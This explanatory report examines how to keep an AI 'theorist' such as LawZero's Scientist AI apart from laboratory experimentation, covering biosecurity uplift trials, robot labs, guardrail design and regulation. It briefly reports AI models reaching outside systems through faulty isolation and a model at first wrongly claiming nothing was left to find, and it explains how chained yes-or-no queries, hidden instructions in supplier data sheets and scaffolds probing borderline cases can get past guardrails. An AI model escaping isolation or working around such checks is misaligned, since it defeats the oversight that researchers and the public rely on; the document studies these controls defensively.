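Even an announcement without details may help an attacker. In the AES project, Claude at first insisted that nothing was left to improve. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems because they think the problems are impossible, and it then found new ideas. Anyone who now tries to repeat the December discoveries knows there is something to find. The companies almost had to announce the discoveries, though, because other organisations need a reason to replace their cryptography quickly.

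Keeping the theorist from running code would have slowed this research without making the result safer, because a person could have run the same calculations and passed the answers back.

### Materials, skill and testing

A design for a harmful organism or chemical hurts nobody until someone makes it. AI could help with the work on paper, the laboratory work or both, and researchers have measured these two kinds of help separately.

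AI models can help novices a lot with biology problems that are solved on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of such problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

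AI models' scores on written tests had already worried researchers in early 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. This score doesn't show that a novice with o3 could do the experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help novices do biology lab work. The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. They had safety training but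 no other instruction in laboratory work, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit is still plausible.

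One explanation is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation, since a video can show people what to do with their hands.

But some participants failed because they chose the wrong materials or method. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one task in which people had to make those choices before starting the handwork. According to the participants' notebooks, 31 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempts, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 who used the right ones, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, which made the handwork look like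 the main obstacle because only 12 succeeded.

If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it suggests that bad theory was much of the barrier, and a better theorist would remove that part without running any experiments. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risks. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much today's models would help.

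Researchers disagree about how much protection the remaining handwork gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. For chemistry, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) points to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed. In the trial, more than nine in ten people failed despite having a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. But they were study volunteers, and someone planning an attack might persist for years.

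In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI help in the laboratory, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A fivefold benefit is well above the range that the trial's results made plausible for 2025 models. The forecast is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests why the trial is worth repeating with current models.

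Novices may also be the wrong people to test. An AI theorist's ordinary users would be trained scientists, who already have the skills the participants lacked. If one of them wanted to do harm, they might lack only the idea. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with experts.

Testing is a barrier even for experts, because most designs fail. A good theorist lowers that barrier by predicting which designs will work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave the model 21 hypotheses that seven academics had tested but not yet published, and asked how likely the experiments were to support them. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could help researchers decide what to test. The same ability would let a malicious group run fewer tests, and so buy less, spend less time in the laboratory and attract less attention.

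### Laboratories that supply the skill

Automated laboratories can provide the practical skill that a user lacks. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information as DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*).

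Laboratories run by AI agents still depend heavily on people. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured the AutoDNA system, prepared its reagents, restocked it and dealt with several equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and don't show that a novice could use the system for dangerous work. But the person who requests an experiment no longer needs the skill to carry it out.

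The AI's developers can't prevent users from weakening the separation between theory and experiment. Even if the developers don't connect the AI to any instruments, a user can copy its answer into an order to a robot laboratory run by another company. Cloud laboratories let users do this remotely. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists these laboratories among the new businesses in biotechnology, a sector whose new entrants create a risk that chemical and biological weapons will spread.

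The operator of a remote laboratory could also stop dangerous work, because they receive every order, whereas nobody sees what a person does in a garage. The barrier to a harmful experiment is then the operator's judgement rather than the user's lack of practical skill. Today's automatic checks are a poor substitute for that judgement. AutoDNA simulates its instructions before running them, which can catch an attempt to measure a sample that isn't in the machine yet, but wouldn't catch a harmful experiment with correct instructions.

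### Mistakes without bad intentions

An honest AI theorist can also mislead well-meaning people. Bad advice may have kept novices in the trial from completing a worrying procedure, but similarly bad advice could injure someone in a hospital or a battery factory.

Scientist AI should make fewer confident errors than a chatbot because it averages over theories. But some errors remain even when its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If the Predictor correctly gives each of 10,000 battery recipes a 99.9% chance of being safe, about ten will be dangerous. A chemist who has seen the first hundred turn out well may stop checking before one of those ten comes up.

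The errors also become more alike if everyone uses the same system. Suppose that 100 laboratories independently assess a solvent, and each has a 1% chance of overlooking a hazard. On average one of them overlooks it, and the other 99 can warn it. If they all rely on a Predictor with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 1% chance that all 100 overlook the hazard together. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the Predictor is wrong, no laboratory is left to notice. The safety bound of Bengio and colleagues does not cover unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes such as the ten recipes.

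Some hazards do not show up in the data. For example, every recorded test of a solvent might have taken place below 40 degrees, while the solvent breaks down and releases gas above 60 degrees. A theory that includes the breakdown fits the records no better than one that leaves it out, and it gets less weight because it is longer. The system would then accurately report its own low estimate of the fire risk for a battery containing the solvent in a hot car. More computing power would not help, because the posterior itself is wrong and only new data could correct it.

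Collecting those data may be the dangerous part. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that informative experiments can do harm, but reply that Scientist AI neither runs experiments nor wants their results. People still run experiments and want the results, however, and they will learn from the system's theories where the interesting uncertainties are.

A guardrail helps if at least one of the competing theories predicts the harm. Suppose biologists want to release a modified microbe in a field, and two equally probable theories disagree about whether it would spread out of control. The guardrail would put the chance of harm at about 50% and block the proposal. But if neither theory accounts for how the microbe could spread, both predict that the release would be harmless. The guardrail would then allow it, and the biologist who approves the experiment would have no reason to object.

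Precautions that don't depend on recognising the hazard are more useful in such cases. A chemist can mix a gram before a kilogram, so an unexpected reaction will probably do little damage. Starting small works less well for anything that reproduces, because a small release may grow.

### Theories about how to build AI

In AI research, as in cryptography but unlike in biology, people can use an idea as soon as they have the computers to try it. An explanation of why some training methods work better than others would help developers build stronger models, including the kind of agent that Scientist AI's designers want to avoid. A system with no goals could therefore hasten the loss of control that its designers are trying to prevent.

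The *TasteVal* results suggest that advice alone can already speed up this research, at least when the task is to improve known methods. Better theories would speed it up more.

Computing power is the main physical barrier here, and theoretical advances lower it too. If someone discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the computation, a group with a tenth as many chips can train the same model. The group with the most chips could also use the method to train a much stronger model.

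This danger is also harder to filter out than a request for a weapon. A question about why a network learns faster from certain data looks like ordinary research, and the answer could improve either a cancer model or an autonomous hacking system. Scientist AI's guardrail would probably let such answers through, because each result about training would only slightly raise the odds of a disaster, which would come years later, after many other people had built on the result.

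Some of those results might also explain how networks acquire hidden goals, which safety researchers need to know. Judging an answer by its subject would therefore not work well either, because a theory that helps people control a model may also help them make it more capable.

### Whoever controls the theorist

Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI, and conclude that access to it will have to be restricted and regulated. Restricting access makes misuse by outsiders harder, but the people who control access still have the best theories.

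The December findings are an early example. The Rupture Brief observes that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is increasingly held only by two AI companies and the officials they consult. None of them shows any sign of intending to exploit it, and publishing the methods now would be worse than keeping them private. But everyone else has to trust this group without being able to check what it knows.

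The Predictor's lack of goals does not prevent people from misusing it. It would answer a dictator's questions as honestly as a doctor's. A government could ask which arguments would split an opposition movement, and a company could ask which of its rivals' products were about to fail. Human analysts sometimes refuse such work or tell a newspaper about it because they care about the outcome. A system designed to have no such preferences would never do either of its own accord. Only the guardrail could block these questions, and the people who control the system decide which harms the guardrail covers.

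### The same theories in defence and medicine

Defenders can also use dangerous knowledge, sometimes before anyone else has it. The flaw in HAWK was found before anyone depended on the scheme, and Wetmore takes this as a sign that the evaluation process worked. Anthropic and OpenAI argue more generally that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

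This argument is convincing when defenders can act on a theory faster than attackers can. Dropping HAWK was easy, but replacing cryptography already in use means changing software across the internet. Even after that change, an attacker who learns the method in 2030 could still read messages that somebody copied and stored earlier.

Defenders may also take longer to understand a theory than an AI takes to produce it. Mythos Preview took about a week to find its attack on the weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If an attack is practical to run, like the one on the smallest version of HAWK, both defenders and attackers can check it just by running the program.

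Medical benefits depend on physical work, just as harms do. Someone has to make a proposed drug and test it on cells, animals and patients, and the trials can take years. An attacker doesn't need approval or care about side effects. But medical researchers have trained staff, legal access to materials and colleagues who can correct their mistakes, while someone planning an attack usually has to work in secret. Governments can also pay for defensive research on a large scale. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in British public funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats.

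For now, most of the people who can put a biological theory into practice are scientists with legitimate aims, so better theories probably help medicine more than they help attackers. Laboratories that run experiments for anyone would reduce medicine's advantage, unless they find out what the experiments are for.

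## What would have to be in place to keep the two apart?

To keep an AI theorist away from the laboratory, people would have to find out what an experiment is for. They would also have to control what the system learns from, remembers and can access, which questions it answers, and how results get back to it. These controls can fail without anyone noticing, because the research carries on as before and may even go faster.

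### Seven requirements

| Requirement | What it prevents | What it costs | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training data, with no signal from later outcomes | Training that favours answers for their effects | The system learns nothing from its successes until the next training run | Someone kept a version because its advice had worked |
| No memory between questions | Plans that build up over many answers | Users have to supply the background every time | The same question gets a different answer after other questions |
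| No tools or network | Experiments in the form of code | No web searches, and people have to run the calculations | Any traffic leaves the computer |
| Restricted question types | Free-form plans and persuasive text | People have to turn their problems into statements | Long series of questions appear in which each narrows down the last |
| People choose the experiments | Dangerous proposals going ahead unread | The time of skilled people | Reviewers approve dangerous proposals that somebody planted as a test |
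| People or narrow machines carry them out | Changes to the plan after approval | Slower and less flexible work | What happened in the laboratory differs from the approved protocol |
| Recorded and delayed return of results | A live loop between answers and outcomes | The system is out of date between training runs | A result shows up in the system's questions before its release date |

Even with the data fixed, the Predictor still has to learn to predict the consequences of its answers, because the guardrail relies on those predictions, but they must not distort its explanation of the past. For example, training should never favour the theory that a solvent is stable just because that theory leads to fewer predicted fires. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training score in two. One part adjusts the Predictor's explanations to fit the records. The other trains it to work out what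 those explanations imply for the future, and the software prevents this second part from changing the explanations. The researchers haven't yet worked out whether this satisfies their formal symmetry requirement.

The ban on memory is easier to test. The Predictor's answer must depend only on the current question, so a tester can ask a question, ask a thousand others and then repeat the first. The two answers to the repeated question should match exactly. This test won't detect a memory kept outside the Predictor, such as a file of earlier answers that a chemist pastes into every new question.

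The harm check, however, needs a record of what users asked before, because questions about the separate steps of a harmful procedure may each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to include such a record in its own questions. The safest arrangement is probably a log that people can read and that no part of the system except the harm check uses.

One requirement is to cut the model off from tools and networks, but operators can be wrong about what they have cut off. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how AI models reached real outside systems during tests in 2026 because of faulty isolation. A laboratory should therefore use a separate machine to monitor outgoing traffic, and not rely on the settings of the computer that runs the model.

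The Predictor accepts only statements of limited length that are either true or false, and it answers with a number. It can't write a persuasive essay, but enough small answers can convey almost any information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one item out of about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). A program could list a million laboratory protocols, ask whether the best one is in the first half, and keep halving the list until it had a single complete plan. Restricting the form of the questions therefore achieves little unless somebody also looks at the pattern of questions over time.

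### One experiment from suggestion to data set

Suppose chemists want to use a new solvent in batteries that may sit in a hot car. Every recorded test of the solvent took place below 40 degrees. The Predictor gives a 70% probability to the theory that the solvent stays stable when hot, and 30% to the theory that it breaks down and releases gas.

Ordinary code suggests experiments by ranking the possible ones by expected information gain. In the top-ranked experiment, the chemists would hold ten full-size cells at 70 degrees for a week. It ranks first because the two theories predict very different results for it.

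**Harm check.** The laboratory has defined the harmful event as an injury to anyone in the building, and it withholds any suggestion that would at least double the odds of one. The guardrail has the Predictor estimate the probability of an injury if the chemists receive the suggestion and if they don't. If the estimates are 0.4% and 0.1%, releasing the suggestion would roughly quadruple the odds, so the guardrail withholds it. The code then checks a smaller version, with one gram of solvent in a steel vessel behind a screen. The estimated probability of an injury is now 0.11%, which raises the odds by only a tenth, so the guardrail releases the suggestion.

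The Predictor's estimate may also be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the guardrail become stricter as uncertainty grows. If the 0.11% could plausibly be as high as 0.25%, a cautious guardrail would use the higher figure and withhold the small test as well.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If the laboratory allows the odds to no more than double over the whole project, and each suggestion multiplies them by 1.1, seven suggestions raise the odds to about 1.95 times their starting level and an eighth exceeds the limit. This assumes that the increases multiply. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to establish how the effects of separate answers combine in each use of the system.

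The chemist who reviews a suggestion that passed the guardrail should also see how many earlier versions the guardrail rejected, because a proposal that passed after hundreds of attempts deserves less trust than one that passed on the second. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of dangerous proposals. If the code submits 100 dangerous variants and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

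Before approving the protocol, the chemist reads what goes into the vessel, how much of it, how hot it will get and what each theory predicts. She adds a pressure valve and asks for a second vessel with an older solvent whose behaviour she knows. Then she signs the revised protocol, and nobody may change it without asking her again.

**Execution.** A technician fills the vessels and sets an oven that can only hold a temperature below a fixed maximum. The oven receives a number and no text from the AI, so it can't follow any other instruction. Someone other than the technician approved the test, and the technician may refuse to run it.

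Suppose the pressure rises and the chemist writes that moisture may have contributed. The next data set records the pressure readings as factual observations and her comment about moisture as a claim she made.

The record should also state why the chemists ran this test. If they mostly test solvents that the system rates as promising, the results are not a fair sample of all solvents, and a system without this information could draw the wrong conclusions. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their mathematics by treating the choice of what to record as part of what the Predictor has to model, but in practice somebody has to write the reason down.

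The solvent's supplier might send a data sheet with a hidden instruction to rate the product as safe. Today's language models sometimes follow instructions they find in documents. In Scientist AI, the instruction would enter the data only as something the supplier wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect this to partly protect against such attacks, but not against someone who corrupts the process that sorts the records.

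With a delay, the Predictor in use doesn't learn the result until the next training run. This prevents a live loop but creates a hazard. The system still gives the stable theory a probability of 70% after the chemists have watched the pressure rise, so another team that asks about the solvent the next day would get an estimate that people already know is wrong. The laboratory therefore needs a separate list of known dangers that is available immediately, and ordinary code should check every suggestion against it.

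### Approving what one does not understand

The chemist in this example could follow both theories. A more advanced system might propose the same test because of a long argument that no chemist can follow, and she would still have to decide whether to run it.

She could still judge a good deal. She knows how strong the vessel is, and the energy in a gram of solvent is limited whichever theory is true. She can ask whether the work exposes anyone outside the room, whether a smaller version would do and whether the effects could be reversed. Hospital ethics committees work somewhat like this. Many members could not explain the biochemistry behind a drug trial, but they can tell whether patients have consented and when the doctors will stop the trial.

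This works less well if the hazard follows from the theory itself. A chemist in 1935 would probably have seen nothing alarming in a plan to stack bricks of graphite and uranium, two familiar materials, because nobody had yet discovered that a large enough pile of them can sustain a chain reaction. If an AI system's theory implied such a reaction, the reviewer would have to ask about it, and the system's answer would have to include it. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to question any step of the system's reasoning in increasing detail, as scientists do when they review each other's work, but they expect many of its quick predictions to remain hard to interpret, as a physicist's intuition about flowing water is.

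People can also judge a theorist by its record without understanding its theories. If the system assigns a probability to each possible result before every experiment, anyone can check later whether the results it gave an 80% probability happened about 80% of the time. But a laboratory that used these records to decide which version of the system to keep would break the requirement about training.

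One way around the conflict is to test each version of the system on old results. A laboratory could seal the results of a few hundred past experiments that the system had no part in and keep them out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues accept fixed tests of this kind as grounds for choosing what to release. A laboratory should also stop using a system that has given dangerous advice. This involves a little selection by outcomes, so the laboratory should record the decision so that the developers know about it.

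A stricter rule would be to refuse any experiment whose purpose the reviewer cannot explain to a colleague. This would delay, perhaps for a long time, the experiments that an advanced AI theorist is best placed to suggest. People can take much longer to check an idea than the system took to find it, as happened with Claude's attack on the weakened AES cipher.

### When approval becomes routine

OpenAI and Ginkgo's laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six months, or about 1,100 a week. A reviewer who spent two minutes reading each one would need 38 hours a week, with no time left to think about them. Most people would also start reading faster after the first few thousand harmless recipes.

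A reviewer's approval rate is weak evidence of whether this has happened, because if nearly all the proposals are safe, careful and careless reviewers will both approve nearly all of them. The laboratory could find out by planting dangerous proposals among the real ones, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The technicians would have a list of the planted proposals so that nobody carried one out.

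Such tests need to be fairly large. If a reviewer catches all of 50 planted proposals, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 planted proposals with no misses. The planted proposals would also have to resemble mistakes an AI might really make, because a reviewer who spots every obvious explosive may still miss a harmless-looking mixture that gives off a toxic gas after two days.

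The alternative is to approve a range of experiments instead of each one, as Ginkgo did with its list of permitted ingredients. People can review the range carefully once, with help from specialists, and a program can then check that every experiment stays within it. For cheap experiments with harmless materials, this is surely a better use of people's time than reading 1,100 recipes a week.

It does mean people no longer choose the experiments, though, and the range tends to grow. Somebody adds an ingredient because a project needs it, then a higher temperature, and nobody reconsiders the combination. A laboratory could track the share of its experiments that an individual person approved. If this share falls from half to almost nothing over a year, the laboratory has become a different kind of system, even if nobody decided that it should.

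### A theorist that knows less

People could also limit what the system knows. A system that has never learned about people, companies or computer networks would struggle to manipulate any of them, even if it had goals.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, has described a proposal of this kind called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The aim is a model that is excellent at science but lacks detailed knowledge of human psychology, and so is much worse at deceiving its users.

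Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, went further and proposed separating the ability to learn from everything learned. Infants show that the two can come apart, because they can learn any language without starting out with the words of one. (MDL stands for "minimum description length", the size of the shortest description of something.)

The proposal assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems by rewriting them. Drexler would have them aim for the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught, rather than for a smarter one, which would be the usual goal. This should strip out vocabulary, history and other facts, because they take up a lot of room and are easy to teach later. However intelligent the system was, it couldn't work out such facts, like the vocabulary of English or of Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language), from mathematics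 alone.

Drexler argues that shrinking would also tend to remove plans. A specific plan for acting in the world has to contain facts about the world, and a system doesn't need those facts to be a good learner. Nobody would need to find a plan hidden in a complicated part of the system, because the rewriting would replace that part with something simpler that does the same job.

People would then teach copies of the small system only what their tasks require and record what they taught. One copy might learn structural engineering and aerodynamics to design aircraft, but nothing about politics. After each task, its operators would restore a saved version so that it retained nothing from the work. Its inputs and outputs would be equations or engineering specifications rather than ordinary language.

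Drexler would compress the system itself. This addresses a weakness in the case for Scientist AI, whose penalty on length applies to theories but not to the network that evaluates them. But a goal could survive compression because it can be much shorter than a plan. "Get more computing power" takes very few bits, and a system could work out the details once somebody had taught it enough about the world.

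A more practical objection to both proposals is that science is full of information about people. A record of battery tests might have a gap every seventh day because the laboratory closes on Sundays. The 720 recipes contain solvents that chemists could buy, which gives some information about what companies produce. Even a set of abstract exercises shows what its authors found difficult and which machines they wanted to build. Drexler concedes that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge.

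The restriction also limits what the system can do. The restriction would suit a system that searches for electrolytes or proves a theorem, but a system for medicine would need information about human bodies, and soon about human behavior too, such as patients forgetting their pills and doctors misreading labels.

It is also late to start, because current models have already read much of the internet. Teaching them to avoid certain topics doesn't remove their knowledge of those topics. Developers would have to start over with filtered data and give up the general knowledge that makes these models so capable. Drexler expected that people could return to an early, harmless version of a system if necessary, but for today's leading models that would mean going back to before most of their training.

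A system that knows nothing about people also cannot serve as the guardrail, because it cannot estimate whether an experiment will hurt them or foresee how they will react to its answers. Scientist AI's designers therefore want a Predictor that knows as much as possible. A laboratory could perhaps use an ignorant system to propose theories of electrolytes and a well-informed one to check the resulting experiments for danger. The well-informed one would need all the protections in the table, but it would only have to answer questions about harm.

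### How a scaffold joins the halves again

Scaffolds can undo most of these requirements without any change to the model, sometimes intentionally. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate code, which people can audit, would handle actions such as searching or using tools. It adds that LawZero is now working on agentic extensions of the Predictor, which its safety case doesn't cover.

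Bengio and colleagues also allow a scaffold to get proposals from an untrusted agent and check them with the Predictor. In a battery laboratory, the agent would choose the experiments and the Predictor would only flag those that look dangerous. The scaffold's own choices would still have to follow explicit criteria that people have audited.

Writing the criteria down makes them visible, but they can still be harmful. The rule "Choose the experiment most likely to give us a patent before our competitor" is explicit, but an auditor would still have to understand what happens when a program applies it thousands of times.

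The definition of harm is also a weak point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that held up against a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They think an imperfect one is good enough because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, and nobody trains the Predictor to get around it. But a scaffold that looks for the most useful experiment that passes the check will end up searching borderline cases, and it will find any loopholes in the definition.

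Laboratories may connect theorizing to experiments more often for convenience than by intention. Suppose a chemist starts by copying the system's suggestions into the robot's software by hand. After a month, a student writes a script to do the copying. The team later lets the script approve any recipe that differs from an earlier one by a single ingredient, because the reviewer has never rejected one of those. Then somebody adds a few lines that paste the results into the next question, which saves an hour a day. The laboratory now has a closed loop, although nobody retrained the model, bought a new machine or formally discussed the change.

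Drexler warned in 2015 that people could build risky systems out of safe components. Checking each component won't reveal that risk, so a laboratory has to follow the whole path from one result to the next experiment and look for a point where a person could have said no. By a cruder test, the loop is closed if everyone goes home on Friday and, by Monday, the laboratory has started experiments that nobody had chosen when they left.

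### Rules for access, DNA orders and remote laboratories

A laboratory's rules don't stop a user elsewhere from taking the system's answer to a company that makes DNA or runs experiments to order, so these companies need rules of their own.

Firms that synthesise DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. In the United States, a federal framework from 2024 tied such screening to public research funding, and an executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. Screening works best against copies of known threats. A good theorist could design a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks different, and a customer could divide an order among several firms. The firms would therefore have to predict what a sequence does and share information about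 suspicious orders.

Remote laboratories could take on similar duties. An operator could verify each customer's identity, ask what an experiment is for, have a specialist review unusual orders and keep records so that others can trace a mistake. This would mainly burden small research groups, which use these laboratories because they can't afford their own and would wait longer for approval. No general law seems to impose such duties on remote laboratories, although they must follow the same rules on dangerous pathogens and chemicals as anyone else.

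Access rules could allow one group of people to question the AI theorist and a different group to order experiments. Anyone who wanted to misuse the system would then need an accomplice or have to deceive a colleague. A large institute could easily divide its staff this way, but it would be awkward for a team of three.

Research rules already treat theory and experiment differently when people do them. A biologist can usually think and write about a virus without permission, but may need a committee's approval to grow it. These rules apply to the experiment regardless of who or what suggested it, so they also cover a technician who carries out an AI's proposal. But they have gaps, and in the United States, for example, some of the most important rules on genetic engineering apply only to institutions that receive federal money.

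No law or company policy in force in late 2026 seems to set different standards for AI that theorises and AI that experiments. The European Union's AI Act counts predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs of an AI system. It also exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which could cover a robot chemist as well as an AI theorist. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, applies based on the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish have mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

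The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring that theory and experiment be kept apart, but it doesn't require this. Companies that sign it have to consider a model's connection to the world, including its access to tools and its degree of autonomy, as one factor among many when they assess its risks.

A more direct rule could require laboratories to register any set-up in which an AI's output can start an experiment without a human decision, and to meet stricter conditions if the materials are dangerous. Inspectors could check compliance without knowing how the model works or whether it has goals. The rule would be much harder to apply to experiments that consist only of code, because any office computer can run them.

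### What governments are paying for

Governments have begun to fund the research behind Scientist AI, but they do not require anyone to use it. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would provide up to C$300 million.

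Reports of this sum differ. LawZero's home page gives it as "up to $300M" without naming the currency, so readers outside Canada could easily mistake it for US dollars. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, confirms that the dollars are Canadian but describes the full amount as secured, whereas LawZero calls it a commitment with an upper limit. Either way, it would be far more than the organisation started with. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* puts its initial donations at a reported 30 million US dollars, while Be Giant put them at 40 million.

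The money is meant to pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Riehl describes the planned system mainly as a monitor and guardrail for AI agents. LawZero also expects it to help researchers in fields from medicine to climate change by generating hypotheses and estimating probabilities.

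These uses call for different arrangements. If an AI theorist advises chemists, its answers can wait until a person reads them. A guardrail for agents has to check each action beforehand, often within seconds, and it needs a record of the agent's earlier actions. It would have to work without some of the delays and human decisions that keep a theorist apart from the laboratory.
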